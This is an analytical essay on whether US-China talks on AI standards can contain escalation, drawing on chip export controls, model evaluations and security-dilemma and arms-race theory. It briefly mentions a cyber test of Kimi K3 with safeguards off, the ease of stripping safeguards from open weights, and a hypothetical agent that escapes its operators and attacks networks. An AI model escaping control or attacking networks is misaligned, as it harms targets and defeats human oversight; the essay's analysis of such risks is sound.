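# Can dialogue on global standards for generative AI contain US-China escalation?

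## The question and the background it needs

The United States and China are the world's two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each government sees the other's progress as a possible threat to its security. The steps each takes to protect itself can look like threats to the other. The two governments have begun to talk about AI, including how to test it and how to warn each other when something goes wrong. The question is whether these talks, and any common standards they produce, can keep the two sides from escalating in response to each other's steps.

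The United States now restricts China's access to chips and holds talks with it at the same time, sometimes in the same week. On Monday 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American chips through data centres in third countries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). On Thursday, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for about an hour, their third meeting of the year. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug. On Friday, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that competition would not affect that understanding, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed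 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. Xi called for joint work against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but the account does not mention armed forces.

### Models, agents and chips

Generative AI produces text, computer code, images or actions from patterns it has learned from very large collections of examples. Most of the systems at issue between the two countries are language models. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, after each batch of predictions to make later ones more accurate. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy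 of them and the computers to run them can use the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Given a goal, it writes a command or opens a web page, reads the result and picks its next step, whether or not a person is watching. Agents matter for security because they can act on other people's computers.

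Developers choose whether to share their models' weights. A closed-weight model stays on the developer's systems, and customers use it through an interface the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the weights once they are released. The strongest American models are closed, while most leading Chinese ones are open. Open weights are cheap to adopt and easy to adapt. They also make it relatively easy to remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous work, as the researcher Chris McGuire explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

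AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers need them in bulk to train a model, and also need them to run it for users. Data centres rent out computing power over the internet, so a company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia without importing it. A ban on selling chips to China therefore does not by itself keep Chinese developers from using them.

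The same model can serve a bank, a criminal and an army, because their tasks draw on the same skills. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the owner who wants to repair them and the intruder who wants to get in. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, on a simulated company network of about twenty machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly twenty hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, with their safeguards switched off for the test. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it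 from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no defenders on duty and contained a deliberate way through, so the result applies to small, poorly protected systems and is weak evidence about how the model would perform against a ministry or a power grid.

Defenders also use these models, and their choice of model does not always follow national lines. Clément Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September how his team had fought off an attack that summer by OpenAI's models. Safeguards on closed American models blocked the team from using them for defence, so it turned to an open Chinese model (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

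Armed forces summarise reports, write code and compare plans, much as companies do. When a rival's models improve at office work, a government therefore cannot easily tell how much the rival's military will benefit.

### Where the two countries stand

American companies lead in AI models, but the size of the lead depends heavily on how it is measured. At the end of October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its general index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Epoch AI, a research group, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. CAISI tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and put it about eight months behind, according to dig.watch's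 *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, gives a different account, putting the performance gap in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a similar gap of 2.7 percent between the two countries' top models.

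The two sets of numbers conflict less than they seem to. A percentage compares scores on some test, and if the test no longer separates strong models well, a gap of a few points can represent many months of work. For example, when Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, it replaced several tests and moved most of the weight to questions or answers that developers cannot see in advance, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. The lag in months is probably the better guide, and recent estimates mostly fall between four and eight months. The lag may be shrinking in cyber, the area that worries governments most. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two recent Chinese open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of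 six to ten months through most of 2025.

How Chinese developers keep up so closely is partly in dispute. American labs and the White House accuse them of distilling American models on a massive scale. In distillation, a developer puts hundreds of thousands or millions of questions to one model and trains another on the answers, which saves much of the cost of training. American labs distil their own larger models into smaller ones, but their terms of service forbid competitors to distil their models. McGuire, who favours tighter controls on China, notes that distillation replaces only part of the training process, and the rest still requires chips.

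The American advantage is larger in chips. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. The best that Chinese companies may buy, under licence, is the H200, a second-tier product of the American designer Nvidia. In January the Commerce Department published the conditions for licensed sales in the Federal Register (2026). They cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must check every shipment, and buyers must screen their customers to prevent unauthorised parties from gaining remote access. Much of this is meant to control who uses a chip, because the chip's design does not determine what it is used for.

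The harm from these limits is harder to judge. Bessent reported in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and judged them "probably many years behind". McGuire argued in July that China was becoming more dependent on American technology. Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, and almost all the cloud chips that can run it come from American firms. Both men may be right if Chinese developers turn down the second-tier chips they are offered and use better ones abroad. The White House alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

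### Who conducts the diplomacy

The Treasury leads the US side of the AI talks with China. Bessent was already running the trade negotiations when AI was added to the agenda. The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, writes and enforces the export controls on chips. The White House oversees both departments, which do not always agree. In November Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides, ABC News reported. Bessent later played down the differences.

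Bessent's counterpart is He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles economic and trade talks with Washington. The two met in New York in September, and China's Commerce Ministry afterwards announced that a dialogue on AI had taken place. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) likewise described the dialogue as part of the economic and trade consultations. The Foreign Ministry handles the wider relationship and often speaks for China in public. Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, attended the Shenzhen meeting with He, according to the Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026).

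Chinese officials speak of an AI Dialogue, while the Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, and speaks of an SI Dialogue. In Yang and Wang's account, Xi asks for coordination on the risks of artificial intelligence, while Trump offers cooperation on super intelligence, along with farm goods and energy.

Having trade negotiators handle AI has a practical advantage, because senior people with direct access to both presidents already meet often. It also means that the same negotiators handle both AI and a tariff truce that runs only until 10 January 2027. They kept chip controls out of September's AI talks, although looser controls were among Xi's main requests before that month's Washington summit (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

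### The argument to be tested

Containing escalation here means only limiting the cycle of moves and countermoves while the rivalry that drives it continues. A global standard is a shared rule, test method or definition for AI, binding or voluntary, that is meant to apply across countries. The case for expecting dialogue on such standards to contain escalation rests on four premises.

1. Part of the danger comes from fear and misreading, and not from settled hostile aims.
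2. Talks and common standards can reduce that part.
3. Each side can believe the other enough for agreements to matter.
4. Such cooperation can last while the rivalry continues.

Premise 1 concerns only the part of the danger that comes from misreading, and the size of that part limits the rest of the argument. If one government is bent on dominating the other and both know it, there is little misreading to correct. A sceptic in Washington may think this of Beijing, and a sceptic in Beijing can point to the chip controls and think the same of Washington.

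Bessent's description of the talks assumes the first two premises. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Premise 2 needs an explanation of how such exchanges would reduce fear, and shared measurement is one possibility. A change of tests can turn a 3-point gap into a 12-point one, so two governments with separate tests could sincerely disagree about who is ahead and by how much. A common method would at least give them the same figures.

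A measure can be well designed and still fail on premise 3. Bessent said in the same speech that the two countries had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Suppose one country uses it to report that an agent has escaped its operators and that its attacks on the other country's networks are an accident. The officials who receive the message have to decide whether it is a warning or a cover story, and the channel's usefulness depends on what they decide.

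Premise 4 requires that governments can keep negotiating while they compete over AI, even after one side pulls well ahead or a summit goes badly. On 9 September, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that Bessent had warned "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Less than two weeks later, Bessent was in New York proposing the alert system to Chinese officials.

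## What a security dilemma is and whether the US-China AI rivalry is one

According to Premise 1, part of the danger between the two countries comes from fear and misreading. This happens in what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, where the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both may end up worse off without either wanting conflict. If the United States and China are in a security dilemma over AI, better information and some mutual restraint could make both safer.

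### Herz, Butterfield and Jervis

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live side by side with no higher authority to protect them. Each group worries that others may attack or dominate it, so it gathers power. Its neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the group more reason to worry. This can happen even if none of them is aggressive.

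The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a very similar idea at about the same time by asking how wars look long after they end. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture published in 1950, he observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while later historians often find two sides that were each half right and caught in a "terrible predicament". He thought the underlying cause was psychological, because leaders know that their own intentions are peaceful but cannot feel the fear that their actions cause abroad. According to Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), Butterfield called this the "irreducible dilemma".

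*`To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008) recounts that Herz thought two adversaries could come to see each other's hostile behaviour as a defensive response to their own, while Butterfield saw no prospect of it. Bessent's hopes for the AI talks assume that Herz was right. Mikhail Gorbachev is at least one good example in Herz's favour. Booth and Wheeler credit the Soviet leader with grasping, after 1985, how threatening Soviet forces looked to the West, and with offering to remove the most threatening of them. But this happened about forty years into the Cold War, and Herz later lost confidence that the United States would show the same understanding.

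Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others, even though there is never a world government. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also blockade other countries and raid their coasts. Jervis explained the differences between periods mainly by two variables.

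One factor is the offence-defence balance, which favours offence when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and an arms race dies down. The balance also involves timing. If the side that strikes first gains a great deal, a crisis is dangerous because both sides have a reason not to wait.

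The other variable is distinguishability, or whether outsiders can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Fortresses cannot move, so a state that relies on them threatens hardly anyone. Weapons that work only by surprise are almost always for attack. Most weapons are less clear. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that practical people could still recognise clear cases of each, even without a fine line between them.

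Together the two variables give four cases:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Postures look alike | Doubly dangerous: states that only want safety arm and act like aggressors | A dilemma, but both sides can be fairly safe at once |
| Postures can be told apart | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; a build-up gives warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis put most of history in the top right cell, since defending is usually easier than attacking but the forces used for defence can also attack. Europe before 1914 came closest to the doubly dangerous case, largely because of what its leaders believed. Trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, but governments expected a short war that the first to mobilise would win. Jervis argued that if they had understood the technology, they would have been in the doubly stable case. Which cell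 AI belongs in therefore depends partly on what Washington and Beijing believe about it.

### Where generative AI fits

A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both owners and intruders, so outsiders cannot infer its operators' intentions from the model itself. They can learn more from how the operators handle the flaws it finds. Operators who want protection tell the software's maker, and the repair usually becomes public. Intruders keep a flaw secret because it becomes useless once the target fixes it, and by Jervis's test a weapon that depends on surprise is offensive. However, outsiders can see only the flaws that are reported. US officials may know that a Chinese company has reported a hundred flaws, but they cannot count the ones it kept secret, and Chinese officials have the same problem with American agencies.

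Whether such a model favours attack or defence depends mostly on how fast patches reach the machines that need them. Defenders benefit because a developer can run the model on a program before release, with full access to the code, while an intruder often has to work from outside. But a hospital may take months to install a patch, and an intruder needs only one unpatched machine to get in.

Secret flaws also give governments a reason to attack early, because a flaw loses its value once the target repairs it, and better models speed up repair. Jervis noted that states must use highly vulnerable weapons, such as unprotected bombers, before an enemy destroys them, and a stock of secret flaws has a similar weakness. A government that expects its rival to check all its own systems with a new model has a reason to use its stock now. Flaw-finding models therefore look doubly dangerous while repairs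 are slow and move towards the top right cell as repairs speed up. Faster repair in both countries would make both safer.

An AI chip is harder to classify, because on its own it neither attacks nor defends. The closest comparison in Jervis's article is a railway. A 1903 British military memorandum assessed building a line to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, but would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the two lines would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money. The memorandum recommended building, but Jervis pointed out that it left out the possibility of neither country building.

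Governments worried most about railways with no commercial value, since only a military purpose could explain them. AI chips nearly always have a commercial use, so a purchase reveals little about the buyer's intentions. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that a civilian purchase reassures foreigners less where private companies must serve the state and where civilian and military industry are closely joined. From the 1990s the United States generally approved sales of dual-use goods to civilian buyers in China and refused those that would directly and significantly help its armed forces. American officials found this distinction harder to apply as Chinese leaders tied civilian and military industry together. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China as a whole.

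Kot cautions that the theory is based on a single case and that a simple contrast between state-led China and free-market America can mislead. The same test can apply to the United States, where some AI developers also sell to the armed forces.

The purpose of the American controls was also hard to judge. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said they were meant to limit China's military capacity and that Washington was "not seeking a decoupling". An industry expert told the New York Times that five years earlier such rules would have sounded like an act of war. Chinese officials had to decide which description to believe, just as American officials had to predict how Chinese companies would use the chips.

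Generative AI thus sits mainly in the top row, where offensive and defensive postures look alike. Its column is less certain and depends on how the technology is used. The two governments' beliefs may push them towards the more dangerous column. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a sense in both capitals that the winner will shape the rest of the century, although no government has a clear vision of what winning would look like. Leaders who believe this have the same reason to hurry as the generals of 1914, whether or not the technology favours the side that moves first.

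### When reassurance can help

Jervis illustrated the problem with a story from Rousseau. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, which they all prefer to a rabbit. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter will stay only if he expects the rest to stay.

Suppose two countries each choose between restraint, such as delaying a dangerous capability until both have tested it, and racing ahead. The table shows how good each outcome is for the country making the choice.

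| Own choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other country restrains. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, since it brings 4 if the other restrains and 0 if not. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3.

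A government that sees a 60 percent chance that its rival will hold back will race, even though it likes mutual restraint best. If the rival makes the same estimate, both race and each gets 2 instead of 4. Each can then cite the other's racing as proof that its suspicion was justified. Reassurance works by raising *p*, but it changes the decision only if *p* crosses the threshold. A rise from 60 to 70 percent is enough, while a larger rise from 20 to 50 percent is not.

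The threshold can also be lowered. If restraining alone scored 1 instead of 0, restraint would be the better choice whenever *p* was above 1/2. Jervis considered the fear of exploitation the strongest driver of the dilemma, so reducing the harm from exploitation is a promising approach. A country with well-defended networks loses less if its rival cheats, so it needs less confidence that its rival will show restraint. Lowering the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 would also reduce the threshold to 1/2. Shared evidence that racing is dangerous could therefore help even if neither side trusted the other more.

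If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint, worth 4*p*, is better only if *p* is greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would get 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by exploiting the other. If the choice comes only once, no level of trust makes restraint the better option.

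Cooperation can be sustained if the choice is repeated, as Jervis also noted. Suppose the two countries face this choice every year, and each holds back until the other races, then races every year after that. Compared with keeping the agreement, breaking it gains a country 1 point in the first year and loses it 2 points in every later year. Keeping it is better as long as a government values next year more than a third as much as this year. But this works only if each side can see what the other did and the contest continues after one side breaks the agreement. A government that expects a single breakthrough to decide everything would expect no later losses to deter it from racing.

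Reassurance can therefore change a single decision only when both governments value mutual restraint more than racing alone. That condition fails once the reward for racing alone reaches 4. No one can measure that reward for Washington or Beijing, and leaders within each government may disagree about it.

### ChatGPT as a threat to a regime

Zeng (2025) argues in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in 2022, raised new alarm in China for two reasons. China feared losing ground to the United States in technology and strategy. It also feared for its ideology and regime security, meaning the safety of a government's hold on power, here the Communist Party's. Rulers can feel threatened by what citizens read even when their country is safe from invasion, and a chatbot can answer political questions in words no censor has approved.

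In *A Reshaped World?*, scholars at Huaqiao University in China argued that leadership in AI would affect the balance of power between countries through productivity, the ability to set standards and the control of information.

China responded by both regulating generative AI to protect domestic stability and building up its own capabilities. The success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek then made the United States anxious, and Zeng concludes that this pushed the race into a new, more intense phase. In this account, each country's progress made the other feel less secure.

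Governments' efforts to protect their regimes have long caused trouble between states. Jervis's example is Metternich, the Austrian statesman who claimed a right to supervise the politics of smaller Italian states because unrest there could spread to Austria. Britain, which had less to fear from foreign revolutions, rejected this claim. China's defence against ChatGPT was less intrusive, since blocking a foreign service or regulating domestic companies does not threaten neighbouring states.

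A rule that Beijing wrote to maintain stability at home can look like propaganda to Washington once people in other countries download the regulated models. According to The Wire China, the US government's AI Action Plan raises concerns about political self-censorship in Chinese models that have to stay within regulatory red lines.

Talks will have trouble easing the alarm that ChatGPT caused among Chinese officials. That alarm did not depend on hostile intent in Washington, so an American promise about weapons would not remove its cause. At best, the two governments could agree to leave each other's domestic content rules alone.

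Zeng's sequence better explains why the race intensified than why it began. The October 2022 chip controls came several weeks before ChatGPT's release, and Kot traces the destabilising pattern in technology relations back to the 1990s. In a separate article in International Affairs, Zeng (2025) found that Chinese strategists admired American leadership in AI and talked more about catching up than overtaking. This contradicts a popular belief in Washington that China is already ahead. Zeng concluded that both countries need to help reduce the risks of a race.

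### Can the dilemma ever be resolved?

There is a serious argument that no agreement could end the dilemma completely. No authority above states can punish a state that cheats. Governments cannot be certain of each other's intentions, and those intentions may change. The technology that makes a country richer also makes it more dangerous. So even two peaceful governments will stay on guard, and each will notice the other doing so.

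Western Europe is the best evidence that the lack of a world government does not have to produce fear. Its countries fought one another for centuries but no longer target each other militarily. Booth and Wheeler call this a security community, a group of states among which war has become practically unthinkable, though they accept that some uncertainty remains, as in all human relations. But Western Europe built its community over decades among liberal democracies with deepening economic ties, while the United States and China are cutting their ties in the technology at issue.

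The most direct objection about intentions comes from game theory. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) used a formal model to show that two trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. How well this describes real governments is contested. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, noted that there was little empirical work on reassurance between states.

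Kydd's result is less useful against the worry that intentions may change, because even a perfectly honest leader cannot bind a successor. The usual reply is that a state that turns hostile must first build ships or missiles, which takes time, and other states will see them coming. This reply is weaker for AI, because a government that already has capable models and the chips to run them can put them to a new use within days.

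Current capabilities are uncertain too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have very good systems that it keeps private (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026).

The claim about dual-use technology is too sweeping. Kot's history shows that the same kind of technology can become easier or harder for others to interpret as a country changes its institutions. Governments can also choose clearer military postures. Jervis argued in 1978 that submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, so a country that relied on them could retaliate without threatening the other side's missiles. A rule that keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands is a similar attempt to separate one use of AI from others. But the rule doesn't limit a general-purpose model itself, whose skills have no equivalent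 of a missile's short range or poor accuracy.

Some suspicion between the United States and China will remain, but its intensity can change a great deal, which leaves room to contain escalation without ending the security dilemma. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*. Xiao considers strategic trust between the two countries unrealistic and proposes limited technical cooperation to make miscalculation less likely.

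### Fear or incompatible aims?

The US-China AI rivalry may not be a security dilemma. Scholars distinguish a security-seeking state, which wants to keep what it has, from a greedy one, which would try to gain more even if it felt safe. Reassurance can calm a security seeker, but a greedy state will treat restraint as an opportunity. Booth and Wheeler argue that once a government decides its rival is definitely a threat, it faces a "strategic challenge" rather than a security dilemma.

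*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party treats AI systems as tools of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition.

Qi (2026), a Chinese scholar at Peking University, similarly argues in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that the two countries' military AI competition is "not simply" a security dilemma and that its effects could be worse, because both hope to use the technology to change the status quo in their favour, not merely preserve it. Qi nevertheless recommends dialogue, because both countries also face risks of accidents and loss of control.

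Taiwan is the clearest case of incompatible aims. Beijing wants to bring the island under its rule and has not ruled out force. Washington sells Taiwan arms and opposes any attempt to settle its future by force. The two governments understand each other's positions fairly well, and a common test for language models would not bring those positions closer.

There is also a security dilemma in the Taiwan Strait. American forces strong enough to defend the island can also threaten China's coast, and Chinese forces strong enough to keep the Americans away can also support an invasion. Jervis described the same problem between the United States and Japan after the American conquest of the Philippines, when neither country could protect its own territory without weakening the other's defences. They partly resolved it in 1922, when Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one and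 the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. Jervis judged the arrangement at least temporarily successful. It eased the dilemma while both countries could accept what they had, but the problem became insoluble in 1941, when Japan sought control of Malaya and the Dutch East Indies.

Primacy is harder to judge. If each country's goal is to be ahead of the other, they cannot both succeed, and the reward for racing while the other holds back is high by definition. Xiao notes that official American documents use the phrase "winning the AI race". Zeng's finding that Chinese strategists talk mainly of catching up suggests Chinese insecurity, but one would expect this from a country that is behind, and it does not show what China would want once it drew level. American talk of winning is also ambiguous, since an official may want to win because second place looks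 dangerous.

Each side's actions should help the other judge its aims, but they help less with AI than with many weapons. Suppose Washington starts with even odds that Beijing only wants security, and that a greedy state would order a rapid military AI build-up 90 percent of the time and a frightened state 60 percent of the time. After one build-up, the probability that Beijing only wants security falls from 50 to 40 percent. After three, if each is independent evidence, it is about 23 percent. But if a frightened state would order the build-up 85 percent of the time, because every modern army wants the technology, three build-ups leave the probability at about 46 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why analysts can watch the same events for years and still disagree about China's aims. Chinese analysts who study American chip controls have the same difficulty.

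Interests inside the United States may also inflate the rivalry. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win the "AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of an AI race serves the companies that promote it. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reports a similar criticism, that such talk exaggerates China's capabilities and helps technology firms and defence contractors. Jervis also noted that states find it especially hard to cooperate when a military-industrial complex makes weapons attractive for their own sake. But commercial motives do not show that the danger is imaginary, since companies can profit from real threats too.

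The evidence best fits a rivalry that is only partly a security dilemma. Fear and misreading plausibly explain much of the alarm over civilian models, chip purchases and cyber capabilities, where each side has to guess at the other's purpose. They explain much less of the dispute over Taiwan, and perhaps little of the contest for first place. Premise 1 therefore holds for part of the danger, though nobody can say with confidence how large a part.

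A government that misjudges whether its rival is frightened or greedy can do harm either way. In the 1930s Britain treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances, and Jervis says the resulting policy helped destroy Europe. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, made the opposite mistake when he told senators that only a guilty country could object to the NATO treaty, ignoring that a peaceful one might fear it. Washington and Beijing cannot rule out either error today. The safest first measures are those that would calm a frightened rival and do little harm if the rival turned out to be greedy.

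## What an escalation spiral is and what containing one would mean

In an escalation spiral, each side's hostile or protective step prompts a matching or stronger one from the other. If Washington restricts chips and Beijing restricts minerals a month later, the two steps belong to a spiral only if the first helped cause the second. If each government acted for its own reasons, calming their reactions to each other would change little.

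Other kinds of competition can look like an escalation spiral. In a commercial race, companies would try to outsell each other even if neither government felt threatened. Moonshot presumably released Kimi K3 to win users, and the model became a security matter when officials in Washington reacted to it. In a one-sided build-up, a state arms for domestic reasons, perhaps because its generals and contractors want the money, regardless of what its rival does.

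A crisis is a particular confrontation that lasts hours or weeks. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) quotes the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs' comparison of short and long races. When a fox chases a rabbit, the race ends within minutes, but foxes and rabbits as species also race over many generations, as each evolves better ways to catch or escape the other. Similarly, one submarine may hunt one ship, while designers spend decades improving submarines and ships against each other. Chip controls and the responses to them resemble the designers' race, which can go on for years without a crisis and isn't needed for one to break out.

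### When threats backfire and when concessions do

In a 1976 book, Jervis compared two ways in which governments bring on the conflicts they are trying to avoid. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the book, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, describe them as mirror images. In the spiral model, a government punishes its rival and expects better behaviour, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The government concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more. Two countries with only minor differences can reach an intense confrontation this way.

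In the deterrence model, the mistake is to concede. The rival believes its threats won the concession, so it threatens and demands more. When the government that conceded finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far. The deterrence model therefore recommends firmness, whereas the spiral model recommends conciliation.

Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024) gives the usual historical examples. Before the First World War, Germany built up its navy to dissuade Britain from acting against German interests. Britain responded by building more ships and moving closer to France. At Munich in 1938, British prime minister Neville Chamberlain conceded the Sudetenland, part of Czechoslovakia, to Hitler, who concluded that Britain would not fight for its allies.

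A concession calms a fearful rival but encourages an ambitious one, so the right policy depends on the rival's aims, which outsiders can rarely see. Some other conditions in the MIT notes are easier to observe. Conceding to a strong state is riskier because it is more likely to credit its own threats for the concession. Conceding something that adds to the rival's power is also riskier, because the rival may then be able to take what it could not before.

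That last condition separates chips from most of what the AI talks cover. Advanced chips give their buyer years of computing power, while an incident channel gives neither side much power over the other. If Beijing turned out to be ambitious, the United States would have lost very little by setting up the channel, but it could not take back a million chips already sold. An American who believes in the deterrence model can therefore consistently support the channel and oppose looser chip controls.

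Butterfield thought leaders cannot feel the fear they cause abroad. The MIT notes add that governments in a spiral believe circumstances forced them to act, and assume the other side knows this. They then see the other side's anger as malice or a bluff.

Reactions to the US chip rule of 16 November 2026 fit this pattern. John Moolenaar, who chairs a House of Representatives committee on China, said the rule closed loopholes China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, called it economic coercion that broke with what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Each man could sincerely think the other side had moved first, because Moolenaar saw the rule as enforcing an existing limit and Guo saw it as imposing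 a new one.

Not every spiral depends on such misreading. Other lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception, and treat spirals that arise from security competition separately. Two governments that understand each other perfectly may still arm in response to each other, because each can see what the other's weapons could do. Explanations can slow a spiral that rests on misreading, but slowing one that rests on real capabilities also requires limits on what each side does.

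### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to write equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model of an arms race follows two countries, A and B, whose levels of arms are x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term dx/dt is the speed at which A's arms are growing. Three things determine it:

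- **Reaction, ky.** The more arms B has, the faster A builds, and k measures how strongly A responds.
- **Restraint, ax.** Arms are expensive, so the more A already has, the less it wants to add. Richardson called this fatigue.
- **Grievance, g.** This is A's constant push to arm, which would remain even if B had no arms at all.

The second equation describes B in the same way, with l for reaction, b for restraint and h for grievance.

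The process settles when neither side's level is changing. Setting both equations to zero and solving them gives x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) for A, and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl) for B. If both countries have grievances, they approach these levels only if ab is greater than kl.

One extra unit of A's arms raises the level at which B would settle by l/b, which in turn raises A's own level by a further kl/ab. If kl/ab is below one, the responses shrink with each round and the process dies down, but if it is above one, they grow and the build-up never stops.

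Suppose the two countries are identical, with restraint of 1 and grievance of 10. If k is below 1, each settles at 10/(1 − k).

| Strength of reaction, k | Level at which each country settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1.1 | Never settles |

Grievance alone accounts for a level of 10. At k = 0.9 the countries' reactions to each other multiply it by ten.

Containing a spiral can now be defined exactly as a fall in k and l, with the grievances g and h unchanged, that makes the process settle or makes it settle at a lower level. If k falls from 0.9 to 0.5, each country's arms fall by four-fifths, even though its grievances remain the same. Reconciliation would be a fall in g and h. Halving both grievances while k stays at 0.9 would only halve the level of arms, to 50. At k = 1.1, halving them would slow the build-up but not stop it.

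One country can contain the spiral alone. Suppose A keeps reacting at 1.1 while B lowers its reaction to 0.8. The product, 0.88, is below 1, so the process settles, with A at 175 and B at 150. B's restraint makes both countries safer from a runaway race but leaves B with fewer arms than A, so a government that cares mainly about its relative position may refuse to restrain itself.

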